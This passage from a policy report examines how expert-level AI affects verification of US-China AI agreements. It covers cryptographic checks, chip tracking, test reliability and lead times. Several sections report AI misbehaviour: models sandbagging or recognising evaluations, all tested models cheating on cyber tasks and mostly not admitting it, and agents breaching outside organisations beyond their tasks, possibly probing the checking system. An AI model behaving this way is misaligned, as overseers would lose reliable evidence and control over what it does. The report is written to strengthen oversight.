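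- **Committing to records.** To swap one record for another, a prover needs two records with the same hash. With a sound 32-byte hash, the best general method takes about 2^128 attempts, or about 11 trillion years at 10^18 attempts a second. Anthropic reports gains of less than tenfold against two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. A tenfold gain here would still leave the prover needing about a trillion years.
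- **Signing reports.** A tap can use signatures built only from hash functions, which don't depend on lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake sees the lattice findings as support for that cautious choice.
- **Keeping secrets.** A rival could copy encrypted data now and wait years for a way to read it. Cankaya's design reduces this risk because confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form.
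- **Computing on private data.** Some methods for calculating with encrypted data depend on lattices. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin has called for alternatives, "at least as a backup". Cankaya's isolated computers don't depend on such methods.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also recommends systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. In a treaty, both states would have to accept the replacement, but they could save time by approving a backup scheme in advance and installing it alongside the first.

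They would also need a rule about who hears of a new flaw. Anthropic shared its lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and gave the US government an early draft. If a US-China monitoring system had depended on those lattices, Washington could have known about the weakness before Beijing. Confirming a reported flaw can take longer than finding it. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Inspectors would therefore need a backup they could switch to before confirming the flaw.

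### When a low score proves little

A capability trigger works only if the test reveals what the model can do. A developer might train a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on the test, to avoid triggering the limits. A model might also sandbag without being instructed to. Sandbagging is easier to hide if the model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because it can then perform badly during the test and normally afterwards.

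Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. A single run can't establish how common this awareness is in other models. If researchers detect it by reading a model's written reasoning, they will also miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

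A rise of that size could change the outcome of a treaty test. For example, limits might take effect when a model completes 50% of a set of cyber tasks. A model able to complete 58% would score about 57% if it recognized 2% of the tasks as tests and failed those on purpose, so the limits would apply. If it recognized 20.6%, it would score about 46%, and the limits would not apply. This example uses the two rates only to show the possible effect, since a model that recognizes a test won't necessarily fail it on purpose.

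A model that cheats by finding the answer key may appear more capable than it is, although its ability to find the key may itself be worrying. In July, AISI found that all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

Once inspectors have ruled out cheating, a high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Treaties should therefore use high scores to impose limits, but require more than a low score to clear a model. Inspectors could compare test results with a sample of the model's ordinary work, which monitoring equipment may already have recorded. They could also test copies saved during training and investigate any sudden fall in ability. In a secure facility, they might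 train a copy of the model to do its best on the test and see whether its score jumps. Each of these checks requires more access to the model than a standard test does.

Tests can also become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

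If a treaty set its trigger at 40 hours, inspectors using that suite couldn't reliably tell a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one. Several recent estimates have the time horizon doubling about every four months. At that rate, models would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The parties would have to pay for new tests continuously and decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a test's ceiling. The cautious rule would treat any such model as having crossed the trigger until a harder test showed otherwise.

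### When AI systems do the research

The cryptography results show how much research a finished model can do without more training. Claude wrote about a billion tokens while developing the AES attack. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, but if each token took 10^12 operations, the writing took about 10^21 FLOP. One chip would take 29 days to do that at the speed in the earlier examples, and reading and experiments would add to the total. The estimate for writing alone is a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report of a training run. If a laboratory directs similar effort at designing better AI, a limit on training won't cover that work.

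AI companies say that their systems already do some of their research and development. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

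Outside evidence points to slower progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it stayed close to that trend with GPT-6 Astra. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam sees no improvement on OpenAI's real research tasks. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

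High automation figures and modest acceleration can both be true, because the remaining human work limits the overall speed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*]

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time humans would have needed, and *s* is how many times faster AI does it. If *f* is 26% and *s* is 10, research goes about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI finished its share instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80% of all research with the same *s*, the speedup would be about 3.6 times. Anthropic's 80% covers code, which is only part of research, so the 3.6 doesn't describe the company today. It shows how quickly the speedup could grow if AI took over the remaining human tasks.

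An agreement could cover inference inside laboratories by capping the share of computing that a developer uses for automated AI research. Inspectors could estimate this share fairly easily if they could classify the work correctly. If 30% of 300 randomly chosen units of computing were AI research, the true share would probably be between 25% and 35%. Classifying the work is much harder, because the same model can serve customers and do research on the same chips.

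Cankaya therefore thinks total FLOP and the split between training and inference are too little information. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work, and he wants evidence that identifies each computation. That would make a research limit easier to enforce, but it would bring inspectors much closer to the work companies most want to keep secret.

### Breaches that nobody has noticed

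Declarations work only if the party making them knows what its systems have done. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, a public health insurance program, and the company learned of it only in August. Until then, an honest government that relied on the company's reports would have declared that nothing had happened. The gap was at least 32 days (June 30 to August 1), longer than the 29 days the example cluster needs to complete a forbidden training run.

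Other incidents also went unrecognized at first. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR later reviewed the agents' records. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

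Government testers had the same problem. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of its work. An agreement that depends on dangerous-capability tests would need similar precautions at every testing site, and a plan for what happens to its limits while testing is suspended.

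A duty to report only known breaches rewards laboratories for not looking for them. The parties could instead require laboratories to monitor their agents continuously, keep logs that the agents can't alter, and search those logs by a fixed deadline. The time limit for reporting would start when the laboratory discovered a breach, or when a reasonable search would have revealed it. Missing logs would count against the government responsible for the laboratory.

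AI agents might also interfere with the monitoring equipment without a government's order. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. An agent whose success depends on passing a compliance check might have a similar reason to examine the checking system. Inspectors who found signs of tampering would then have to consider whether an agent had acted on its own, as well as whether the equipment had malfunctioned or a government had ordered the tampering. Isolating the equipment from agents as well as people would prevent some of these cases, and complete logs would help inspectors determine the cause of the others.

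### AI on the inspectors' side

The people who design and operate the checks can use the same skills. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found exploitable flaws in almost every piece of software it examined, including major cryptographic libraries. Designers could have AI attack a monitoring device for months before anyone installs it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, much less than replacing faulty equipment in every data center. The attack on HAWK is a good precedent because it exposed the weakness while the scheme was still a candidate.

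Designers gain more from this testing than attackers do if they can fix the flaws they find. They can correct a flaw in a prototype before they install the equipment, but removing one from thousands of sealed devices might take years. States would also have to share their results. If one state had much better AI and hid some of the flaws it found, testing would make the equipment look safer without removing the flaws most useful to that state.

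AI can also speed up analysis. CIRG's cryptographers used AI models to help optimize the lattice attack and estimate the resources it would need, and they published their assessment on the day Anthropic released its results. In data centers, Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. If a system screens a million a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, people have to review 1,000 false alarms, and lowering the rate to 0.01% reduces that to 100. Fewer false alarms help only if the system still recognizes violations. Because the models that AISI tested cheated on their own tasks, inspectors should regularly insert known violations to see whether the system reports them.

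Better analysis also exposes more of what the prover wants to hide. For example, Daley notes that patterns in chip availability and outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. If two states have access to the same records, the one with better AI may learn more from them, which would give the other reason to demand tighter limits on what each receives.

Running the analysis in an isolated facility that released only the answer to an agreed question would limit this exposure, but each side would still need to inspect the AI system's instructions.

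### Measures that weaken, hold or improve

| Measure | Effect of expert-level AI | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on the operator's ordinary servers | Weakens | AI attackers have many possible flaws to exploit, and the operator controls the surrounding network |
| Small recording devices under joint guard | Probably hold | Different designs, guarded sites and attack tests that nobody has yet completed |
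| Chip counts, seals and site visits | Hold | Inspectors need physical access, and people must still move the equipment |
| Hash commitments | Hold | The parties choose a strong hash function and can replace it |
| Cryptography based on structured lattices | Long-term confidence weakens | No practical break exists, but the parties need a backup scheme |
| Low test scores used to clear a model | Weaken | A model may recognize the test or deliberately fail it |
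| High test scores used to trigger limits | Hold for a time | Inspectors must rule out cheating and replace tests that become too easy |
| Limits on training alone | Weaken | Finished models can do more of the research through inference |
| Declarations based on what a company knows | Weaken | Agents may cause breaches that the company discovers months later |
| Attack testing before installation | Improves | Designers must fix the flaws, and states must share them |
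| Analysis of records and images | Improves | The same analysis can reveal more secrets unless the parties restrict its output |

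## What can be verified after months, after a few years and after new chips

Chip counts, seals and site visits should hold up well against expert-level AI, and states could start them sooner than most other measures. Jointly guarded recording devices may need years of development, and redesigned chips would take longer. If that work is done, two governments could check compliance with more rules in 2031 than they could if they reached an agreement next year.

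The table gives the full ratings by Harack and colleagues for their six example agreements.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
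| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Training caps, safety tests and limits on research depend largely on the fifth row. Harack and colleagues think such rules could become verifiable "within a few years" if governments seriously pursue that goal.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. The two judgments are compatible, because solving those problems is much of what five years of serious effort would have to achieve. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of those answers have not been built or stress-tested. The "yes" in the fifth row is therefore a forecast that research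 will succeed, and it is bolder than theirs because it covers small data centers as well as large ones.

Published lead times for individual measures vary widely:

| Measure | Estimated lead time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, cameras and random chip counts | Can start at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
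| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Network taps and other off-chip devices | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including their spread through the stock | Scher and Thiergart |
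| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |

### Within months

Declarations, inspections, interviews, whistleblower channels and satellite monitoring need no new technology. A chip register would start with good information about owners and poor information about locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centers Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments should be able to find more. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts.

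States could also switch chips off, which is much easier to check than what working chips are computing. If monitoring leaves doubt about some hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator power it down while inspectors continuously confirm that it stays off. If doubt remains, they would have the whole facility shut down. Inspectors could do most of the checking with a camera and a power meter, without exposing a model or a customer's data.

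At the earlier rental price of $2 per chip-hour, keeping chips off for a year would cost about $175 million in lost computing for 10,000 chips, and about $20 billion for the 1.16 million H100e that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025. More elaborate checks are worth developing partly because they let permitted work continue, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to make an agreement easier to accept.

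These measures could support a register of large sites, a freeze on building new ones, or an emergency pause in which the largest known clusters shut down. They could give only weak support to advance warning of training runs, because counting chips doesn't show inspectors what the chips are doing. A training cap at sites that stay in use would require much deeper access.

Inspectors would see a building's layout and how many chips it holds, but wouldn't need to see code. Interviews are more intrusive because employees may know secrets unrelated to the agreement. The delays are likely to be political and legal, since a government has to admit the inspectors and legislators may have to protect whistleblowers. Military sites would be especially slow to open, so Harack and colleagues, as well as Scher and Thiergart, advise governments to keep AI data centers away from them. Moving a cluster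 off a military base after signing an agreement could take longer than building the register.

### Using access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors can use serial numbers, cameras and visits to track chips that can't report their own location. Verification may therefore be feasible at short notice if leaders want it enough to let inspectors into their buildings.

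Temporary access to code could also make power meters and network sensors harder to fool. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors watch known jobs run, with access to the code, and label the readings each job produces. A program trained on the labeled readings could then compare later readings with the operator's declarations. If an operator declared that 128 H100s were serving a certain model and the readings didn't fit, inspectors would ask to see the code again.

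Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as highly feasible within two years, but they don't know how much readings vary between similar jobs or whether the method would withstand a determined state. Inspectors would learn valuable secrets while the code was open. As a precaution, they could live on site, with restricted communication home, until the secrets lost their value. That might take months or a couple of years if AI were advancing quickly.

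Restricting the connections between chips would require no access to code. Operators could link chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and outside connections too slow for groups to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to guard the cables.

Access is hard to scale. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so four posts at each of 100 sites would take 2,000. Many of them would need technical training and security clearance, and the host would see each one as a possible spy. Coe and Vaynman's history of arms control suggests that states often refuse such exposure even when they want the agreement. Access can shorten the wait for technology only if a government accepts the risk of spying.

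### Within a few years

Engineers can add taps, sensors and secure processors to existing data centers. Together with a mutually verified data center for confidential checks, this equipment could help verify compliance with a cap on training at declared sites, a list of permitted models, and a requirement that the model in use be the one that passed safety tests. It could do less to verify limits on AI R&D automation, because the same model can both do research and serve customers.

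Estimates of how long it would take to set up verification range from weeks to years. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months, and so relies on parts that suppliers already make instead of newly designed chips. Harack and colleagues think off-chip devices might need only several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for a secure processor in a tamper-proof case. Lucid Computing has given itself 18 months to build a pilot on 16 chips and test it against attacks.

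The shorter estimates are plausible for producing a working device, but showing that a rival state can't defeat it takes longer. For network taps, Baker and colleagues list three remaining tasks: designing or identifying suitable taps, building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and developing a method for checking a cluster's traffic. The first two are more practical, and a manufacturer can estimate when they will be done. The third is a research problem that may turn out to be easy or very hard, so nobody can reliably predict when it will be solved.

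Building a mutually verified data center could also take years. Scher and Thiergart say it might have to be built in a neutral country, and both sides would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain had planted a weakness in the chips. The closest precedents, open-source processors that anyone can examine, are far slower than AI chips. Cankaya's design uses redundant computers from separate suppliers to try to avoid needing such a processor, which could save a lot of time if it survives attack testing.

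This equipment would bring the verifier closer to sensitive data than counting chips does, though a well-designed system would release only a short result. The host would have to accept foreign devices on its cables, and guards beside them, for as long as the agreement lasted. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, because companies would otherwise resist it.

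Securing the models belongs in this period or later. If someone steals a model, copies can run on computers inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping each dangerous model inside a few closely monitored data centers, which may be the only way to monitor all its inference. They cite a RAND study suggesting that security against the most capable states could take many years, so work on it has to start well before any agreement that depends on it.

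### After new chips

Redesigned chips could certify each job they ran, work only with a current license, or run models but not train them. They could support detailed rules at small sites, where stationing inspectors would be impractical. Fewer foreigners would have to enter the buildings, but the monitoring would be built into the hardware that does a country's most sensitive computing. Beijing's complaint about the H20 chip shows that a government may object to this.

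Harack and colleagues see no obvious solution to several difficulties. Nvidia and Huawei might both have to take part. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state would have to trust a rival's factory or find a way to supervise production there.

Even a perfect new chip takes time to spread. If the world stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and no old chips fail,

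share of chips that predate the redesign after *t* years = 1 ÷ *g*^*t*

If the stock of AI chips triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, old chips make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. If the stock grows by 30% a year, they still make up 59% after two years. An agreement that restricted chip production would therefore slow the spread of the secure chips it might later depend on.

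The old chips would still matter as their share fell. If the redesign arrived when there were 20 million H100e in the world, all but the few chips that had failed would still exist two years later. They would be enough for 2,000 clusters that could each complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. States would have to monitor the old chips with retrofitted equipment, lock them up or destroy them, so new chips can't fully replace the earlier measures for many years.

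### Why some of the work can't be hurried

Engineers can't test a monitoring system against attacks until a pilot exists, and factories shouldn't mass-produce it until that testing is finished. More money can pay for several pilots at once, which is sensible when nobody knows which design will withstand the attacks. But a design with a serious flaw has to be changed and tested again. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a location-reporting processor that can be added to existing chips, and another year to mass-produce and fit it.

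Testing for false alarms can also take years. As calculated earlier, a weekly check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to average one false alarm per site every ten years. To be 95% confident that a device meets that standard, engineers need about 1,500 consecutive checks of honest work without a false alarm. One test site running a check every day would take about four years. Twenty sites could finish in 75 days, but someone would have to persuade 20 operators to host the pilot, and the shorter test might miss faults that appear only in a hot summer or as the equipment ages.

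Installation depends on trained people as well as parts. Suppose each tap covers 256 chips, and a joint US-Chinese team can fit and inspect two taps a day. Counting each H100e as one chip, China's stock at the end of 2025 would need about 4,500 taps, which ten teams could install in 11 months. The United States has roughly 14 million H100e, if its 72% share of recent sales reflects where the chips are. It would need about 56,000 taps, which would take ten teams 11 years. With 100 teams it would take a little over a year, but the two governments would have to recruit and train those teams in advance.

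Some of the preparation is useful even without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on where exported chips are and who uses them, and suggests that export enforcement could be used to test methods for later international agreements. It rates location checks based on signal delay as highly feasible and not invasive. A government that ran these checks for two years would learn how often honest customers fail them, but less about how to make them withstand a foreign state that physically controls the chips.

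### Money and staff in 2026

The serious effort that Harack and colleagues assumed has not begun. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million, on technical research into verification for international AI agreements. He counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects, fewer than three of which had more than five full-time staff. At $30,000 each, £15 million would buy fewer than 1,000 H100s.

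Milton's figures are estimates, and he runs Amodo, which would benefit from the British funding he proposes. But the figures fit other signs that the field is small. Cankaya, for example, also describes a shortage of people and of a shared vision. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the workshop in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, so the people with relevant skills far outnumber those working on the problem full time. More funding could bring some of the others into full-time work fairly quickly.

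How that money is divided also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus on stopping violations at monitored sites, with less attention to keeping new chips inside the system and finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable first as the computing needed for a violation falls. If funders pay only for taps and recomputation, governments could end up monitoring some sites very well while violations happen elsewhere.

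Developers also need to know which rules governments care about. Amodo has asked companies and governments to say which claims they most want to verify, because some tools work for several claims and others for only one. Without an answer, engineers may spend two years on a check for a rule that negotiators never choose.

### Six doublings in two years

AI will keep changing while engineers build the equipment. If METR's time horizon for AI tasks doubles at a steady rate,

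growth during a program = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a 24-month program, a 64-fold increase. If a model has a 16-hour horizon at the start, its successor at the end could handle tasks of 1,024 hours, or about half a working year.

| Length of program | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 196 days |
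|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 13-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 48-fold |
| 60 months | 32,768-fold | About 640-fold |

These figures extrapolate a trend that may not last. METR found a doubling time of about 196 days over its full record since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The measure is also disputed. METR itself doubts its results above 16 hours, and success on self-contained test tasks may be a poor guide to performance on messy projects in a real company. Being able to do tasks 64 times as long also doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. The five-year figure in the four-month column shows how far the extrapolation goes, from 16 hours to about 260 working years.

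Even at the slower rate, designers have to plan from the start for AI attackers stronger than today's. They also have to plan for violations on smaller clusters, which efficiency gains will have made possible by the time the equipment is ready.

Lead time can also matter after an agreement begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. As each country has less time to respond to cheating, deterring it takes more monitoring. In the paper's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement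 can last 31.8 months.

If the two countries started building a cheaper monitoring system on the day the pause began, and it took 24 months to install, it would be ready five months too late. Gan's numbers come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so the dates aren't predictions. The model also leaves out the security risk of admitting inspectors. And because the response time shrinks as computing power grows, states could slow that decline by limiting chip production during the pause.

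### What scientists prepared for the nuclear test bans

Amodo cites two Cold War programs as models for verification research. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency began one of them, Project Vela, in 1959, while American and Soviet diplomats were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. One part of the project funded research on how to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes and helped set up a worldwide network of standardized seismometers. Another part developed satellites to detect explosions in space and, later, in the atmosphere.

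The treaty signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After four years of preparation, the United States put the first two Vela satellites into orbit that October, a week after the treaty took effect. They gave it a new way to monitor part of the ban. Research on underground tests had not settled the argument over inspections, but the seismometers later helped scientists monitor limits on those tests.

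The Joint Verification Experiment dealt with one of those limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty capping underground tests at 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure an explosion accurately enough. In August 1988, Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Besides using seismometers, they lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it to determine how powerful the explosion was.

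The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment gave each side practice with the other's equipment and showed that foreign scientists could work at a highly secret site. It wasn't the only reason for this progress, because relations between the two countries were also improving rapidly. The experiment also involved measuring only one physical quantity, the size of an explosion, whereas a check on a data center may have to establish which model ran and what it did.

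Milton writes that between 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. A government can run this kind of rehearsal without a treaty or a rival's cooperation.

### Proposals for joint technical work

Milton wants the UK AI Security Institute to host joint verification experiments with companies and other governments, as part of an international program that would begin in 2027. The institute would first review existing pilots and try to disguise training as inference to test whether the equipment detects this. He also wants Britain to put verification on the agenda of the AI summit in Geneva next year. Britain's data centers could serve as test sites, and its cybersecurity agency could provide attackers as skilled as a state's.

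Harack and colleagues suggest that governments give academics and civil society groups from different countries room to work together on verification. They also recommend open projects whose designs anyone can examine, and rewards for people who find flaws. The US-China dialogue, which the Institute for Progress would use to prepare verification measures, could sponsor some of this work. None of these proposals requires either government to accept a limit on AI first.

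In a modest first experiment, the US and China could each run a series of jobs on a cluster of perhaps 1,000 chips, declare what the jobs were, and secretly include a few that broke an agreed rule. Visiting engineers would use their own taps and meters to look for the violations, and both sides would publish how many the engineers caught and how often they wrongly flagged a job that followed the rule. Negotiators would need these detection and false-alarm rates for a real agreement. Both countries could use older chips and a published model, so that neither had to expose its best work or relax its export controls.

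## Deciding when coordination should begin

People use "early coordination" to describe both a joint experiment on a thousand older chips, which could start next year, and a US-China cap on training, which almost certainly could not. Discussions of timing should therefore distinguish four starting dates: when engineers begin research on verification, when governments begin talks, when monitoring begins, and when binding limits take effect.

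The harm from starting too soon grows with each of these steps. Research that no treaty ever uses wastes a modest amount of money. Talks take officials' time and may reveal what a government fears. Monitoring exposes secrets even if no limit follows. A binding limit gives up useful technology, and a state that complies while others don't may also lose its lead. The timing of each step also depends on the others. If a limit relies on equipment that takes three years to develop and install, and leaders want the limit in force by January 2030, engineers have to start by January 2027.

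The main disagreement is about binding limits. Scher and Thiergart, as well as MIRI, argue for moving early. The Institute for Progress would prepare now and restrain AI research only if defined danger signs appear. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. Leicht goes further in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, arguing that meaningful agreement in advance is nearly impossible.

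| Position | Research and talks | Monitoring | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Now | Start tracking chips now | As soon as leaders will accept them |
| At a threshold | Now | Company disclosure and intelligence work now, cooperative checks once they are ready | When AI research automation becomes dangerous |
| After a shock | Draft treaty texts and open back-channels now | Build the tools before the crisis | When a crisis changes what leaders will accept |

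Leicht only partly fits the last row. He wants short, narrow proposals ready for leaders to use, and is less hopeful about building verification tools because he thinks both powers would still distrust the tools.

### The case for starting early

The number of untracked chips keeps growing. If the world's stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents doubles each year, it will reach 80 million in two years. A factory register started now would record 60 million of them as they were made. If governments wait two years, inspectors will have to trace all 80 million after the fact.

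Scher and Thiergart suggest steps that need no treaty. Governments could track the resale of advanced chips and require large computing providers to report where their data centers are. They could also offer tax incentives to universities and small companies that move their chips into large shared facilities, or give them cheap access to computing so they don't need their own chips. Each of these would leave fewer places to inspect later.

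Methods also spread. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that AI systems will rapidly improve AI, that ownership of powerful hardware will widen, and that the chip supply chain will have fewer bottlenecks to watch. Any of these developments could make reliable monitoring impossible.

The longer coordination is delayed, the stronger the attackers that verification may face. The security standards that Scher and Thiergart discuss treat an operation with 1,000 skilled people and a budget of $1 billion as the most serious threat, and few states can mount one. Once AI reaches the level of human experts, they suggest, a state's top operations might look more like 100,000 expert AI systems. An agreement that begins only then would rely on checks designed for weaker attackers. Scher and Thiergart don't claim that starting early would solve this completely, and they think it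 is probably futile to design checks today that would withstand superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues extend the argument to the limits themselves. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they would set a low limit soon. Setting it too early would mean losing years of benefits, but a limit that comes too late may be useless. Their conclusion depends heavily on the probability of extinction, and a government that puts it at one in 100,000 has little reason to accept the same loss.

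An early rule may also target the wrong thing. A cap on training, for example, would miss the danger if finished models carry out the dangerous research. Negotiations that start early may likewise focus on the wrong issue. Leicht points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer-market legislation. Once AI became politically important, heads of government reopened compromises their officials had already reached, and the law almost failed. A treaty process that started with deepfakes and later had to cover military power would probably go worse.

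This is a good argument against fixing detailed limits early, but a much weaker one against tracking chips early, because inspectors could use the same chip register for a training cap, a limit on automated research or an emergency shutdown. If the danger never materialized, governments would have paid for a register they didn't need. Early limits also don't yet have the political support they require.

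### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress doubts that automated research justifies restraint today, since its effects remain uncertain. Its authors would have the US government's AI testing center write guidelines in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk. They give four illustrations, which they don't put forward as actual proposals:

- Models improve by more than a set amount within a set time.
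- An AI system develops an efficient attack on a major encryption method such as AES.
- Someone uses AI to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set investment.
- One or more incidents involving misaligned AI cause a set level of harm.

If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving resources out of the riskiest research. Even then, development could still go much faster than it does now. Better defenses would raise the level of capability at which restraint becomes necessary, since a country that can patch its software quickly can tolerate a more capable hacking model.

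The institute's other reason for waiting is that nobody can yet verify a narrower rule, so a reliable international deal today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. Without better tools, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing". Fist and colleagues therefore say that their strategy will be impossible to carry out unless preparation begins now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that these preparations would give states "more moves they can make on the gameboard".

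A threshold is useless if a company crosses it and nobody outside notices. The best indicators are inside the companies: how often people review the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. American law requires companies to disclose very little of this. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Evidence about Chinese laboratories would come largely from American intelligence agencies, and Beijing would have a similar problem getting evidence about American laboratories.

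The institute proposes putting government staff inside leading companies, encouraging companies to publish more about automation, and requiring reports of serious incidents. These measures would help the US government see what American companies are doing, but they wouldn't show the Chinese government. An international threshold therefore needs some monitoring that both sides accept, and that monitoring has to be running before anyone crosses the threshold.

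Delay also forces the threshold down. If a capability doubles at a steady rate,

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose experts decide that automated research becomes dangerous when models can complete tasks that take a skilled researcher 160 hours, about a month of work. The length of the tasks models can complete, called their time horizon, doubles every four months. Three months may pass before the next test, followed by three months of negotiation and six of installation. Time horizons would double three times during that 12-month delay, so coordination has to begin when they reach 20 hours. Last spring, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so newer models may already have passed 20 hours.

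If the equipment is already in place and the two governments have agreed on their response, the delay might fall to four months. The trigger could then be a time horizon of 80 hours, which allows eight more months of unrestricted development. A government that wants to restrain AI as late as possible therefore has the most reason to prepare early. Time horizon is a crude measure of danger, but the same arithmetic works for any capability that grows this way.

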